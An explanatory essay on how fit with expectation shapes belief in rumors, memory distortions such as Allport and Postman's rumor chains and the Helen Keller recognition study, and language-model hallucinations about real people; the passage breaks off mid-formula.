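# Plausible falsehoods: how fit with expectation shapes belief in rumors and in what language models say about people

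## What it means for a false claim to be plausible

A claim is plausible to a person when it fits what they already believe about the world or about the people it concerns. A plausible claim can still be false, and researchers have long studied such claims in work on rumor, memory and testimony. They now also come up in research on artificial intelligence. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from human writing which things usually go together, and they sometimes make false statements about real people.

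Edmund Tarrowby is a fictional bookkeeper at a furniture company. A rumor spreads that he was convicted of embezzlement. In another version, he was convicted of poaching sturgeon. He has no convictions, so both versions are false, but only the embezzlement fits his job. That fit can have an effect in three places.

A claim's plausibility can affect how people judge it. A new colleague who hears the embezzlement story may simply believe it, but if she heard the sturgeon story, she would probably ask where it came from.

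It can also affect what she remembers. Suppose she heard only that Tarrowby left his last job after a disagreement about the accounts. Months later she may recall that money went missing, though nobody told her so. Psychologists would say she drew on a schema, which is organized general knowledge about a kind of person, event or place that people use to fill in what they haven't been told. The claim that money went missing is then a schema-consistent falsehood, a false statement that fills a gap with what the schema would lead people to expect.

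Fit with expectation can also shape a claim before anyone hears it. A person who has to write a paragraph about Tarrowby, knowing only his name and job, will think of trouble with money long before trouble with fish. Evidence about one of these effects does not settle whether the others occur. A program could write falsehoods that fit expectations even if every reader was fully skeptical. Readers could also accept such falsehoods without question when programs produce them no more often than odd ones.

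### Rumor, fluency and hallucination

A rumor is an unverified claim that passes from person to person. In *Have You Heard?*, the philosopher Dentith (2013) counts a claim as a rumor once someone has heard it and told it to someone else. David Coady, another philosopher Dentith discusses, requires the claim to have passed through many people. A rumor can be true under either definition. In 2011, for example, Twitter users shared the news of Osama bin Laden's death almost an hour before the White House announced it.

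Processing fluency is the ease with which a person reads and understands a statement. People tend to judge what they process easily more favorably, and *Illusory implications* (2025) reviews findings that this extends to judgments of truth. In an experiment described in *Processing of veracity cues* (2025), the psychologists Reber and Schwarz printed true and false statements in either black or yellow ink on white. Participants judged the hard-to-read yellow statements true at about the rate of chance and the black ones true more often, whether or not they were true. A claim that fits expectation may well be easier to process, but fluency and plausibility are different, since ink color affects how easily people can read a statement without changing how well it fits their beliefs.

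A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call hallucinations "plausible falsehoods", but they use "plausible" very broadly. They divide a set of plausible strings of text into valid strings and errors, and their examples of errors include a misspelled greeting and a miscount of the letters in a word. By this broad usage, the sturgeon story and the embezzlement story both count equally as hallucinations. The definition leaves open whether models are more likely to produce the embezzlement story.

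Some theorists define hallucination without mentioning truth. *Innovation* (2026) defines a "fact" as anything that belongs to the range of documents from which the training text came, and counts a model as hallucinating if it gives any probability to a statement outside that range. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. This definition is convenient for proving theorems, but it doesn't help Tarrowby. If a newspaper in the training text had printed the embezzlement story, a model that repeated it would harm him just as much without hallucinating in this sense.

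A language model is a probability distribution over text. Developers run a very large collection of writing through it and adjust its internal numbers so that, given the words so far, it assigns a high probability to the word that actually came next. To produce text, the program computes a probability for each possible next word (or piece of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. After "The bookkeeper has a conviction for", "embezzlement" would probably get a far higher probability than "poaching", and the calculation need not involve any court record. Kalai and colleagues trace errors to the attempt to match the distribution of language from limited data. They warn against blaming the word-by-word procedure, since people also produce one word at a time when they speak. In a later stage, post-training, developers refine the model, often to reduce hallucinations, and some systems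 also search the web before answering. These steps can make false answers rarer, but the text still comes from learned probabilities.

### How far a report should move a belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a standard for how much weight prior belief deserves. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are the hearer's odds before she hears the report, and the posterior odds are her odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is how often the source asserts a claim of this kind when it is true, divided by how often the source asserts one when it is false. A colleague who passes on 90 percent of true stories of this kind and 10 percent of false ones has a ratio of 9.

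If the hearer gives the embezzlement a prior probability of 0.2, the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The colleague's report multiplies the odds by 9, giving 2.25, which is a probability of about 0.69 (2.25/3.25). If she gives the poaching a prior probability of 0.001, a report from the same colleague raises the odds from 1/999 to 9/999, which is a probability of about 0.009. She now thinks the embezzlement is more likely than not, but still has good reason to dismiss the poaching.

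The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* connects this arithmetic with the familiar maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The evidence can also build up, because the ratios of independent reports multiply:

| Independent sources, each with a ratio of 9 | Probability of embezzlement | Probability of poaching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| One | 0.69 | 0.009 |
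| Two | 0.95 | 0.075 |
| Three | 0.995 | 0.42 |
| Four | 0.999 | 0.87 |

It takes four independent sources to make the poaching more likely than not. A second colleague who only repeats the first is not independent and adds no evidence. The table also gives both stories the same ratio, which would be a mistake if the source tended to invent stories that fit expectations.

The hearer has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but her prior of 0.2 implies that one bookkeeper in five is an embezzler. If the real figure were one in 500, the same report would justify a probability of about 0.018, not the 0.69 she reached. She has probably confused the question of how many bookkeepers embezzle with the question of which crime a bookkeeper is likely to have committed, if she has committed one. Embezzlement is a good answer to the second question, but very few bookkeepers have committed a crime at all. A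 claim can fit a schema well and still have a tiny prior probability, and Bayes' rule doesn't correct the error of using the feeling of fit in place of the base rate (how common the thing is in the relevant population).

### Sound defense or entrenched error

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, think people could hardly do without relying on plausibility. Humans depend on what others tell them, and others are sometimes mistaken or dishonest. Communication could not have remained worthwhile, they argue, unless hearers had ways of guarding against misinformation. They call these mental mechanisms epistemic vigilance. Hearers use them to assess the content of a claim as well as the competence and honesty of its source. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where people trust one another not to collide partly because everyone pays some attention to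 everyone else.

On this account, checking content takes little effort. To understand a remark, a hearer has to call up some related beliefs, and will notice if the remark clashes with them. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Medical training takes years, so either Lucy is wrong or Gil is not a doctor. Whether you reject her claim or give up your belief depends on how firmly you hold the belief and how far you trust her. The check covers only the few beliefs that the remark brings to mind, and Sperber and colleagues call the resulting assessment "imperfect but cost-effective".

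The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, one of these authors, has since taken the argument further. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that even when people spread wild rumors, the failure is a bug in mechanisms that otherwise work well, not a sign of general gullibility. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he called the most basic of these mechanisms "plausibility checking" and said that a good argument or a trusted source can lead people to accept a claim that fails this check. He also answered the worry that people who reject whatever conflicts with their beliefs will never learn. Someone who thinks the Nile is 5,000 miles long and hears that it is 3,000 may, at worst, ignore the correction and "get stuck" at 5,000, he said, but will not conclude that it is 6,000.

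That answer works for the Nile, where the new claim conflicts with the old belief, but not for Tarrowby. His colleague starts out overestimating the chance that a bookkeeper is a thief, hears a falsehood that agrees with her expectation, and goes from 0.2 to 0.69, which is further from the truth. Mercier would presumably reply, as he did about mistaken beliefs in general, that people who start with a false belief made the mistake on their own and communication is not to blame. That is a fair defense of the mechanism, but in making it he would concede that the mechanism offers no protection where the expectation itself is wrong, which is the other side's central complaint.

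Critics add that the error can become harder to correct over time. A hearer often has to judge how reliable a source is, and she may do so by checking whether its claims match her expectations. If she does, she will trust a truthful person less for saying that Tarrowby has a clean record and trust the person with the embezzlement story more, so next time she will listen to the wrong one. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to study how much misjudging the quality of their evidence harms otherwise optimal reasoners. They compared judging sources by expectations with judging them by whether their claims prove true. A hearer may never learn whether gossip about a near-stranger was true.

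David Coady thinks a community can judge a rumor better than a single hearer can. A rumor that has survived many tellings has got past many people who could have stopped it, and he takes that as some evidence of its truth. C. A. J. Coady disagrees and considers rumor a diseased form of testimony, because it can start from mere speculation and tellers may embellish it. Dentith largely sides with David Coady and sees passing on rumors as a kind of fact-checking, in which each hearer compares the story with what she knows. But he grants that plausibility can easily fool us, and that a hearer may scrutinize the teller less when the story fits her expectations. The fact-checking works well when somebody in the chain knows Tarrowby. Otherwise, each hearer compares the story with the same assumptions about how bookkeepers behave, so approval from fifty of them provides about as much information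 as approval from one.

Another objection is that people often do not check claims at all. *Belief* defends what philosophers call the Spinozan view, that people automatically believe a claim as they process it and rejecting it takes effort. The best-known support comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues, who showed participants statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. Participants who were distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody in the study had any reason to care what a Monishna was. They point to a similar experiment by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, which used statements such as "Patrick is a good father". Participants could learn something about Patrick from the fact that the statement was false, and automatic acceptance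 disappeared. This reply is good but limited, because people have little reason to care about a lot of what they read about strangers.

Research on news partly supports both sides. *The Psychology of Fake News* (Pennycook and Rand, 2021), a review of the field, reports that people believe more of the news that suits their politics but are also better at telling true from false within it. Both findings can hold because belief in true stories can rise more than belief in false ones, even as both rise. In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate* (2026), Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues asked 503 people to judge headlines. Confidence in a particular judgment went with accuracy, while confidence in one's general abilities went with inaccuracy. The result for particular judgments favors Mercier's view, at least for news headlines.

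In *Rethinking misinformation through plausibility estimation and confidence calibration* (2026), Guigon, Geay and Charpentier argue that plausibility is often the earliest filter on belief. They worry that social media platforms distort the cues people use to judge it by promoting emotional and partisan material. They propose training people to judge plausibility better, for instance by teaching them to compare a claim with base rates, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such training would carry over to misinformation.

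How reliable plausibility looks as a guide to truth depends heavily on which falsehoods an experimenter picks. If every true item is ordinary and every false one is odd, a participant who rejects whatever sounds odd will get a perfect score, and plausibility will look like an excellent guide. If the false items are as ordinary as the true ones, the same participant will do no better than chance. A fair test needs odd truths and ordinary falsehoods as well as the easy cases. The results would support Sperber and Mercier if people who check claims against their beliefs were more accurate over the mix of claims they actually meet, and if good arguments or trusted sources persuaded them of the odd truths. The results would support the critics if people accepted with full confidence falsehoods that fit an expectation independent records show to be wrong, and then thought less of whoever corrected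 them.

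## The subway picture experiment and later field studies of rumor

During the Second World War, the American psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman studied what happens to a story when people pass it on. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, rumors spread that Japan had wiped out the fleet and that Washington was hiding the losses. President Roosevelt denied these rumors in a radio address on February 23, 1942. In *The Basic Psychology of Rumor*, Allport and Postman (1945) report that they happened to question about 200 college students three days before the speech, and that 68 percent believed the losses were greater than officially reported. Two days after the speech, about 44 percent of students who had heard or read it believed this, compared with about two thirds of those who had not.

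They concluded that a rumor needs a subject that matters to people and evidence that leaves them unsure. Their 1947 book, *The Psychology of Rumor*, turned this into a formula:

R ∼ i × a

R is the amount of rumor, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence. Because the formula multiplies importance by ambiguity, it predicts no rumor when either is zero. Edmund Tarrowby's coworkers may gossip about his supposed conviction, but strangers have no reason to care, and checking the court records would remove the ambiguity. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, in his encyclopedia article *Rumor*, thought the formula had the right variables but noted that nobody had demonstrated the exact relationship between them.

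The formula leaves out plausibility. It predicts how much people will talk, but not what they will say. Of 1,000 rumors collected from all parts of the country in 1942, 66 percent expressed hostility toward some group, 25 percent expressed fear and 2 percent expressed wishes. One rumor was that Jews were evading the draft. It did not last long, which Allport and Postman attributed to plain evidence of heavy Jewish enlistment. But the evidence did not change the expectation behind the rumor, and when food ran short, people blamed Jews for the black market instead.

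### Retelling a picture nobody in the chain had seen

Rumors are hard to follow through everyday life, so Allport and Postman created small ones in the laboratory. They projected a slide of a lively, detailed scene while six or seven participants waited in the next room. The first participant came in and stood where he could not see the screen, and the experimenter or someone in the audience described the picture to him, mentioning about twenty details. The others then came in one at a time, and each heard the story from the participant before him. Participants were told to repeat the story as accurately as possible. The audience of 20 to 300 people could compare each version with the picture, which stayed on the screen.

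Psychologists call this kind of experiment, in which each participant retells what the previous one said, a transmission chain. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had used the method before Allport and Postman, who ran it with more than forty groups, including undergraduates, Army trainees, hospital patients, teachers, police officers and schoolchildren.

In 11 of the experiments, the stories lost about 70 percent of their original details over five or six retellings, so a description with twenty details would end with about six. Allport and Postman called this leveling. Most of the loss came in the first retellings, and by the end the story was short enough to repeat by rote.

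The details that remained stood out more, an effect the researchers called sharpening. Some tellers described a subway train as moving when it was clearly standing still, and a single large Black figure became "four" or "several." One participant who had heard a badly garbled version of the subway scene decided there must have been an accident. Later participants accepted this and elaborated on it.

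Allport and Postman explained which details survived and how they changed by assimilation, their word for how a retold story shifts toward the tellers' expectations and interests. One picture showed a drugstore in the middle of a block, and in the retellings it moved to the corner, where Americans expected a drugstore to be. Kilometers on a signpost became miles. In a battle scene, a Red Cross truck was carrying explosives, but participants usually reported medical supplies. A fair test of plausibility needs details like the explosives, which were in the picture but unexpected, and participants usually replaced this one with something more plausible.

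Participants also added details. Some versions of the battle scene gained a chaplain or several dead people, but none gained anything out of place, such as a ballet dancer. These additions are very clear examples of schema-consistent falsehoods, because the tellers were trying to be accurate and had nothing to gain from making things up.

Unusual wording sometimes survived, though. The phrase "a boy stealing and a man remonstrating with him" stayed intact through one whole series of retellings, apparently because the word "remonstrating" caught each listener's attention. An unusual word can help people remember a statement, even though they may change an unusual fact into a usual one.

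### The razor

The most famous picture shows a white man on a subway car holding a razor while he argues with a Black man. In over half of the experiments with this picture, the final report put the razor in the Black man's hand, and in several he was brandishing it or threatening the white man.

If tellers were simply mixing the two men up, equally often in both directions, a later teller would be as likely to undo the error as an earlier one was to make it, and on average no more than half of the chains would end with the razor in the wrong hand. A share above half therefore suggests a pull toward the stereotype. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of chains, which the 1945 article does not give. The article also does not describe the obvious comparison, a reversed picture with the razor in the Black man's hand.

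The article also doesn't break the razor result down by participants' race or age. It reports that Black participants, who took part alongside white ones in some groups, almost always avoided mentioning color. One of them heard about a Black man in a zoot suit and passed on only that the man was "possibly" Black. When police officers retold a picture with a policeman in it, they came to center the story on him and take his side. So people's interests could also change a story, and different groups changed it in different ways.

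Allport and Postman could not say whether hatred or fear had led people to move the razor to the Black man's hand when they retold the story. The stereotype of Black men with razors was so common, they wrote, that a person with no hostility might make the change without thinking. Someone who repeats a false accusation because it sounds normal can do as much damage to the accused as someone who repeats it out of malice.

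### How psychologists misreported the study

Participants in the experiment heard a description of the picture, often at fourth or fifth hand, rather than seeing it. Many later accounts turned it into a study of eyewitnesses, in which people look at a picture, or even at a real event, and remember the razor in the wrong hand. Treadway and McCloskey examined these distortions in the research literature on eyewitness testimony in *Cite unseen* (1987). In *Effects of racial stereotypes on eyewitness performance* (1989), they wrote that researchers had widely cited the study as evidence that racial stereotypes can cause dramatic errors in what witnesses perceive or remember, and that this claim rested on inaccurate accounts.

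The mistake persists in a textbook figure, Macmillan's *Spreading Rumors*, which reproduces the picture. Its caption mentions the retellings but describes people's "memories of the event" as drifting toward the stereotype until they remembered the man with the razor as Black. The mistake also persists in summaries in which the first participant studies the picture and then describes it from memory.

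Allport and Postman's own terms describe this history rather well. The retold version omits an awkward detail, that one person looks at the screen and describes it to someone who can't see it. This makes the experiment shorter and more familiar. The retold version also agrees with something many psychologists already had good reason to believe, that stereotypes affect witnesses. Professionals accepted this plausible version even though they had the original in their libraries.

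In *Rumours greatly exaggerated*, the British psychologists Boon and Davies (1987) reported the experiment that people thought had already taken place. They showed 107 students slides of a knife attack on the London Underground. Half saw a fight between two white men, and half saw one between a Black man and a white man. The knife was always in a white man's hand. After 45 minutes of distraction, the students wrote an account and also had to choose between the original slide and one that showed the wrong man as the attacker. Those who had seen a Black man and a white man were significantly less accurate, but only if they took the slide test before writing their account. Stereotypes may well mislead eyewitnesses, but this effect depended on the order of the tests and is much weaker evidence than a razor changing hands in over half of the cases would be.

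### Rumors that people did not distort

A few years after Allport and Postman's book, Schachter and Burdick studied rumor outside the laboratory, at a girls' school. The principal abruptly removed four students from their classroom, and the researchers planted a rumor that connected the removals with some missing examinations. In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion* (1955), they reported that the rumor traveled far more when the issue was important to the girls than when it wasn't, which supports the first half of the formula. They also found "absolutely no indication of distortion," and contrasted this with what the chain experiments would lead one to expect.

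These findings conflict less than they seem to. The rumor about the examinations was short, and Allport and Postman had found that people repeat short statements faithfully. If a laboratory chain started with the short version left at its end, it would probably show little distortion too. But short messages can also change. In *Mass Communication and The Study of Rumor*, De Fleur (1962) observed that the changes Allport and Postman described were common in laboratory and classroom studies, but he also found them in a six-word message that spread freely through a town.

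When the issue was important, the schoolgirls also speculated far more and came up with new rumors. Falsehoods can therefore multiply even when nobody distorts the original story. Shibutani describes a similar case from Peterson and Gist's (1951) study of a town's talk about the murder of a 15-year-old girl. People suspected a man who had employed her as a babysitter, and then spread further reports about his absence from a party at the time of the crime, his marriage, and facts the police were supposedly hiding. Allport and Postman denied that rumors grow like snowballs. Shibutani thinks both sides are partly right, since each item may get shorter while people keep adding new ones.

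*A study of a rumor* (Festinger, Cartwright and colleagues, 1948) describes a rumor about the researchers' own work. They were running a program of community activities in a housing project when residents began to say that the research was communist-inspired. The program quickly bogged down. According to Shibutani, various details supporting the charge then emerged.

Rumors can also become more accurate as they spread. Shibutani cites Theodore Caplow, who studied American soldiers in the South Pacific during the war. The soldiers tried to check what they heard because their safety could depend on it. They dropped details that officials denied, and they stopped listening to men who had been wrong before. Participants in a transmission chain can do none of this because each has only one source and cannot ask questions.

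Allport and Postman defined rumor as a claim that circulates without "secure standards of evidence," and doubted that the word still applied where people could check a story against, say, a newspaper. On that definition, the rumors Caplow studied among soldiers do not count against their account. But the definition also makes their broadest conclusion, that rumor is never a valid guide to belief or conduct, more or less true by definition. And people who hear a story usually can't tell whether it fits the definition, because they don't know whether anyone who passed it on could have checked it.

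### Plausible to a group

In his book *Improvised News* (1966) and in the encyclopedia article, Shibutani treats rumor as collective problem solving. He thinks it is a mistake to start from the picture of a message that decays as it passes down a line. When something unexpected happens and official news is missing or not trusted, people pool what they know, guess at the rest, and discuss it until they settle on the interpretation that seems most plausible given what they all take for granted. They challenge and drop details that don't fit and add others that seem relevant, so a rumor tends to become more plausible as it develops.

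A rumor does not necessarily become more true as people discuss it. Shibutani's example is the German army that invaded Belgium in 1914. The soldiers had expected no resistance and were shocked when the Belgians used guerrilla tactics. Many had heard about the francs-tireurs, the French irregulars who had fought German troops in 1870. They concluded that Catholic priests were inciting people to murder, that there were machine guns in the church towers, and that civilians were mutilating the wounded. The soldiers discussed these rumors a lot, but all their discussion drew on the same stories about 1870. Applying David Coady's argument that a rumor gains credit by surviving many tellings would have led to the wrong conclusion here.

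According to Shibutani, how critically a group judges reports depends on how excited its members are. When excitement is mild, he says, people judge reports critically and end up with versions that are both plausible and fairly accurate. When it is intense, as in a disaster or a mob, they accept reports that suit the general mood and that they would otherwise question. Bored people may pass on stories they do not believe, for entertainment. He inferred these patterns by comparing many case studies, so they are more useful as a guide to what to look for than as measured effects.

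The sociologist Gary Alan Fine also studies rumor as something people do together. *Rumors during organizational change* (2013) cites his work with the psychologist Nicholas DiFonzo for the point that rumors are "collective enterprises" and more than personal thoughts. If that is right, plausibility is partly a shared standard. A story has to fit what group members can assume about one another's beliefs, and a doubter may keep quiet. Shibutani notes that once a view is widespread, people who still doubt it face considerable pressure to conform, and that seeing others act on a rumor makes it more credible. He adds that propagandists find it hard to plant a rumor because its content drifts toward whatever the target group finds plausible.

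Tarrowby's coworkers might therefore settle on embezzlement as the explanation even if several of them, asked alone, would have called the story unconvincing. A single hearer's prior probability doesn't account for this group influence.

### Who believes rumors in a war

The political scientists Kelly Greenhill and Ben Oppenheim studied the match between the person and the rumor, whereas many earlier studies looked for a type of person who believes rumors. According to Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, interviewers visited people at home in 2012 in two regions with long-running insurgencies. They interviewed 1,600 people in the conflict zones of southern Thailand, 400 in a comparatively peaceful area, and 1,500 in Mindanao in the Philippines. They asked each person about two rumors then circulating in the country, one about security and one about the economy, including whether the person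 had heard each rumor and how far they believed it.

In *Rumor Has It*, Greenhill and Oppenheim (2017) found that belief in rumors varied widely. People were more likely to believe a rumor if it agreed with their worldview, if they felt threatened, or if they had heard it before. Education, income, age and gender predicted belief poorly. "What matters is whether or not the rumor nestles neatly within someone's worldview," Greenhill told Poynter.

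A survey of this kind can't fully separate causes from effects. A person who believes that the army is planning an attack will feel more threatened because of it, and may also be more likely to remember hearing about it. Greenhill and Oppenheim found no evidence that education, income, age or gender determine belief in a rumor, which leaves room for small effects. Poynter's article goes further, opening with the claim that belief has "nothing to do with" education, gender or where a person lives. But where a person lives may matter, since Greenhill said that rumors were more likely to resonate in times of crisis than in times of peace.

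People who accepted rumors more readily were also more likely to think that the conflict could not be solved. Here too it is unclear which causes which, since people without hope may be readier to believe bad things. One experiment suggests that rumors themselves do harm. In *Beyond Hate Speech*, Mjelva, Schutte and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered survey experiment (with its plan fixed in advance) on 3,075 participants, and concluded that it takes very little for online rumors to raise tension between groups in a divided society.

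*Seeing is disbelieving*, published in the same journal as Greenhill and Oppenheim's article, argues that belief in wartime falsehoods depends on how close people are to the events as well as on their worldview. People near the fighting have ways of finding out what happened that others lack. *Truth Discernment and Personal Exposure in the Syrian Civil War*, which draws on interviews with 179 Syrian refugees in Turkey, quotes one from Damascus: "I did not believe what I could not see." This fits what Caplow found among soldiers. Expectation affects belief most when people cannot check for themselves, as is usually the case when they hear a story about a stranger.

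### A friend of a friend

People who can't check a rumor can still ask where it came from, and false rumors often come with a source that sounds credible. In 1969, a false rumor spread in the French town of Orléans that Jewish shopkeepers were kidnapping young women from fitting rooms. Many people said they had heard it from a friend whose father was a policeman on the case. If everyone had reported the source correctly, the policeman would have been one step further removed with each retelling, but people kept describing him as a friend's father. Altay, Claidière and Mercier (2020), in *It happened to a friend of a friend*, studied what such attributions do and why they last.

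In their first study, 501 people from the United States, Britain and Ireland imagined that a friend told them about a local danger, such as a bear that had escaped from the zoo. The researchers varied the friend's source and asked how sure participants were that the story was true, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

| What the friend said about the source | Average rating |
|---|---|
| "My father, who works at the zoo" | 4.49 |
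| A friend whose father works at the zoo | 4.11 |
| A friend | 3.43 |
| A friend of a friend whose father works at the zoo | 3.33 |
| A friend of a friend | 3.28 |

Altay and colleagues call these ratings plausibility, but they measure belief after a person has weighed both the story and its source. The bear fits expectations equally well in every row. Ratings in the second row were 0.42 standard deviations higher than in the third, a modest difference. In a repeat with 299 people, the difference was 0.24 standard deviations and not statistically significant, but it was significant when the researchers combined the two studies.

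The top row works best, but few people can use it without telling an obvious lie, since their friends know what their fathers do. The second row requires only a small lie. In the next study, 184 participants read a rumor that came with a credible source and then told it to an imaginary best friend, who asked how they knew. Of the 106 who mentioned the credible source, 74 placed it two steps away, as "a friend's father" or the like. Many of these 74 were placing the source one step closer than it was, which the researchers call source shortening.

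A third study, with 694 participants, also varied the story. Some people read about a serial killer in town, others about one who eats women. Participants were more willing to share a story when it was more plausible and when it came from a credible source. These two effects were similar in size (regression coefficients of 0.31 and 0.34). A shorter chain of sources also made people more willing to share, but the effect was smaller (0.15).

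But credible sources were easily lost. Participants who had received one left it out 36.5 percent of the time, while those who had not received one made one up only 3.1 percent of the time. When the researchers used these rates to simulate a long chain, the policemen and zookeepers nearly disappeared. About 80 percent of the rumors ended up with just "a friend" as their source, although rumors in real life continue to cite policemen.

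They propose that this happens because people hear a rumor more than once. They estimated that someone who hears the story attributed to a credible friend of a friend has a 0.45 probability of passing it on in that form. If each person hears the story from only one other person, each telling produces an average of 0.45 tellings of the same form in the next round, and the form dies out. If everyone hears it from two people, the average is 2 × 0.45, or 0.9, which is still too low. With three, it is 1.35, and the form can survive. Their simulation of 1,000 people gave the same threshold of three.

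Source shortening can mislead a hearer who tries to follow Bayes' rule. Three people who each mention a friend's father in the police sound like three independent sources, but all three may have got the story from one person who made it up, through many more steps than anyone admits. According to studies that Altay and colleagues review, rumors in workplaces and small military units are nearly always true. People in these settings tend to name their source. When someone says "John told me that Mary was going to be sacked," the hearer can ask John, and John has a reason to be careful about what he says.

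### What a laboratory chain leaves out

Allport and Postman listed five ways their chains differed from real rumor. An audience was watching, which made people cautious (without one they gave about twice as many details). The instructions asked for accuracy. Participants could not question the person before them, they retold the story almost at once, and they had no personal stake in it. All of these except the ban on questions should make the laboratory version more accurate than the real one, so Allport and Postman expected rumor outside to be worse. The soldiers in the Pacific suggest that being able to ask questions can outweigh the other four differences. People who can ask questions and have a strong reason to want the truth may correct more errors than time and emotion introduce.

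Later experiments added some of the conditions missing from the subway picture experiment. Walker and Beckerle (1987), in *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission*, had half of their 24 students watch a classmate fail an oral test they were about to take themselves. These students repeated rumors more eagerly than those who had spent the time on easy sample questions. DiFonzo, Bourgeois and colleagues (2013), in *Rumor clustering, consensus, and polarization*, replaced the line of people with networks whose members exchanged hearsay by computer, which let the researchers watch groups form a shared view.

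Chain experiments also require every participant to pass the story on. Outside the laboratory, most people who hear a dull or incredible story don't repeat it. Since people prefer to share what they find plausible, the experiments may understate how strongly expectation affects which rumors circulate, even if they overstate how much people distort the ones they pass on.

The chains are a good measure of the direction in which a story changes when nobody passing it on knows the facts. The participants who heard about the subway car did not know them, and neither do most people who hear that a bookkeeper they have never met has a criminal record.

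## The Helen Keller experiment on false recognition

A story can gain a false detail even if nobody retells it, because a reader may later remember more than it contained. In *Intrusion of a Thematic Idea in Retention of Prose* (1974), the psychologists Sulin and Dooling gave people a short passage about a wild, stubborn girl whose parents could not manage her and finally hired a private teacher. Some participants read that the girl was Carol Harris, an invented name. Others read the same passage about Helen Keller, the American author who became deaf and blind as a small child.

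The passage did not mention deafness or blindness. Participants later took a recognition test, in which they judged whether each sentence in a list had been in the passage. The researchers had added to the list a sentence about the girl being deaf and blind. A week after reading, people who thought the passage was about Keller strongly tended to "recognize" sentences like this one, according to *The Nature and Functions of Schemas* (Brewer and Nakamura, 1984). Textbooks usually give the rates as about 50 percent for the Keller group and 5 percent for the Harris group.

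Apart from the name, both groups read the same words, so the difference must come from what people already knew about Keller. *LTM in Natural Settings*, a chapter of the open textbook *Cognitive Psychology*, describes another passage from the study, whose subject was either Adolf Hitler or an invented man, Gerald Martin. People who read the Hitler version often thought they recognized a sentence about his obsession with conquering the world that was not in the text. The effect was stronger after a week.

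The added sentence about Keller was true, so participants were wrong only about what they had read.

### Bartlett's ghost story

The idea that people rebuild a story from general knowledge goes back to Frederic Bartlett's book *Remembering* (1932). Bartlett had English students read "The War of the Ghosts," a Native American folktale in which a young man goes to war alongside ghosts, comes home, and dies at sunrise as something black comes out of his mouth. The students wrote the story down from memory several times, at increasing intervals. They left out names and events, and they made what remained more familiar and logical. In one student's version of a folktale, "paddling a canoe" became "rowing a boat."

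Bartlett chose unusual stories because it is easier to spot what an English student has added to a tale that is not English. He thought people remember an outline of a story and fill in the rest from their schemas, which produces the kind of change that Allport and Postman later called assimilation in rumors.

Bartlett published examples of what individual students wrote but no overall figures, and several later attempts to repeat his results failed. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed his procedure closely and succeeded. They tested people on "The War of the Ghosts" after 15 minutes, after a week and, for as many as they could find, after six months. Over time, people forgot more of the story, and the proportion of distorted material grew. At long delays, people also added statements with no basis in the original.

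Memory is often accurate and detailed, not mostly invention. Ost and Costall (2002), in *Misremembering Bartlett*, point out that Bartlett recorded cases of impressively detailed and accurate recall and tried to explain them with the same theory. Alba and Hasher (1983), in *Is memory schematic?*, concluded from a review of the evidence that people's memories are far richer and more detailed than schema theory would suggest. In a word-list experiment reported in *Bartlett revisited*, people who recalled the same list repeatedly got about as many words right each time, but accuracy dropped sharply when the list passed from person to person.

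### How blindness gets into the passage

A reader who sees the name Helen Keller may think of blindness while reading and store that thought with the passage. A week later, the reader can't tell which parts were on the page. Psychologists call this inference at reading.

She may instead add the blindness when she tries to remember. By then she has only a vague memory of a passage about Keller's difficult childhood, so she fills in the details from what she knows about Keller, and the result feels to her like a memory.

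Or she may be guessing. She has no idea whether the sentence was in the passage, but most accounts of Keller's childhood mention her blindness, so she answers yes. In ordinary life this would be a good guess, but it fails here because the researchers wrote an unusual passage.

Dooling and Christiaansen (1977), in *Episodic and Semantic Aspects of Memory for Prose*, tested the first explanation. They had people read about Carol Harris and told them only a week later, just before the test, that she was really Helen Keller. These people also falsely recognized sentences that fit Keller. They could not have thought of Keller's blindness while reading about Harris, so they must have added it at the test. Inference at reading may still contribute when people know the name from the start. The experiment also cannot separate reconstruction from guessing, because both happen at the test.

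The growth of the error over a week doesn't show which explanation is right either, because forgetting the exact wording would increase the error under all of them. Brewer and Nakamura think that people lose the wording of a text first and are left with the filled-in schema, and that after a very long time they may have little except general knowledge. A reader who has lost the wording can no longer tell her own inferences from the sentences she read, has more gaps to fill, and has to guess more often.

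A study of people's memory for an office offers better evidence against pure guessing. Brewer and Treyens (1981) asked participants to wait in the office, supposedly because the equipment wasn't ready, then took them to another room and asked what they had seen. Brewer and Nakamura report that participants listed several typical office objects that had not been there. Nobody had suggested these objects, whereas participants in the Keller experiment only had to say yes to a sentence in front of them. People can also guess when they write a list, but they have less reason to, since they can leave out anything they are unsure of.

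### How to separate memory from guessing

Gushue and Carter (2000), in *Remembering Race*, explain the difference between memory sensitivity and response bias with a story about Old MacDonald, who has a farm with ducks, cows and pigs. A later test includes some details that were not in the story, such as that he wore overalls or raised chickens. Memory sensitivity is how well people can tell what was in the story from what was not. Response bias is how ready they are to say a detail was in the story when unsure, and the stereotype of an old farmer may make them readier to say this about the overalls.

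A simple model puts this into numbers. Let *d* be the probability that a person really remembers whether a detail was in the story, and *g* the probability that she says yes when she doesn't remember. Then:

yes to a detail that was in the story = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *g*

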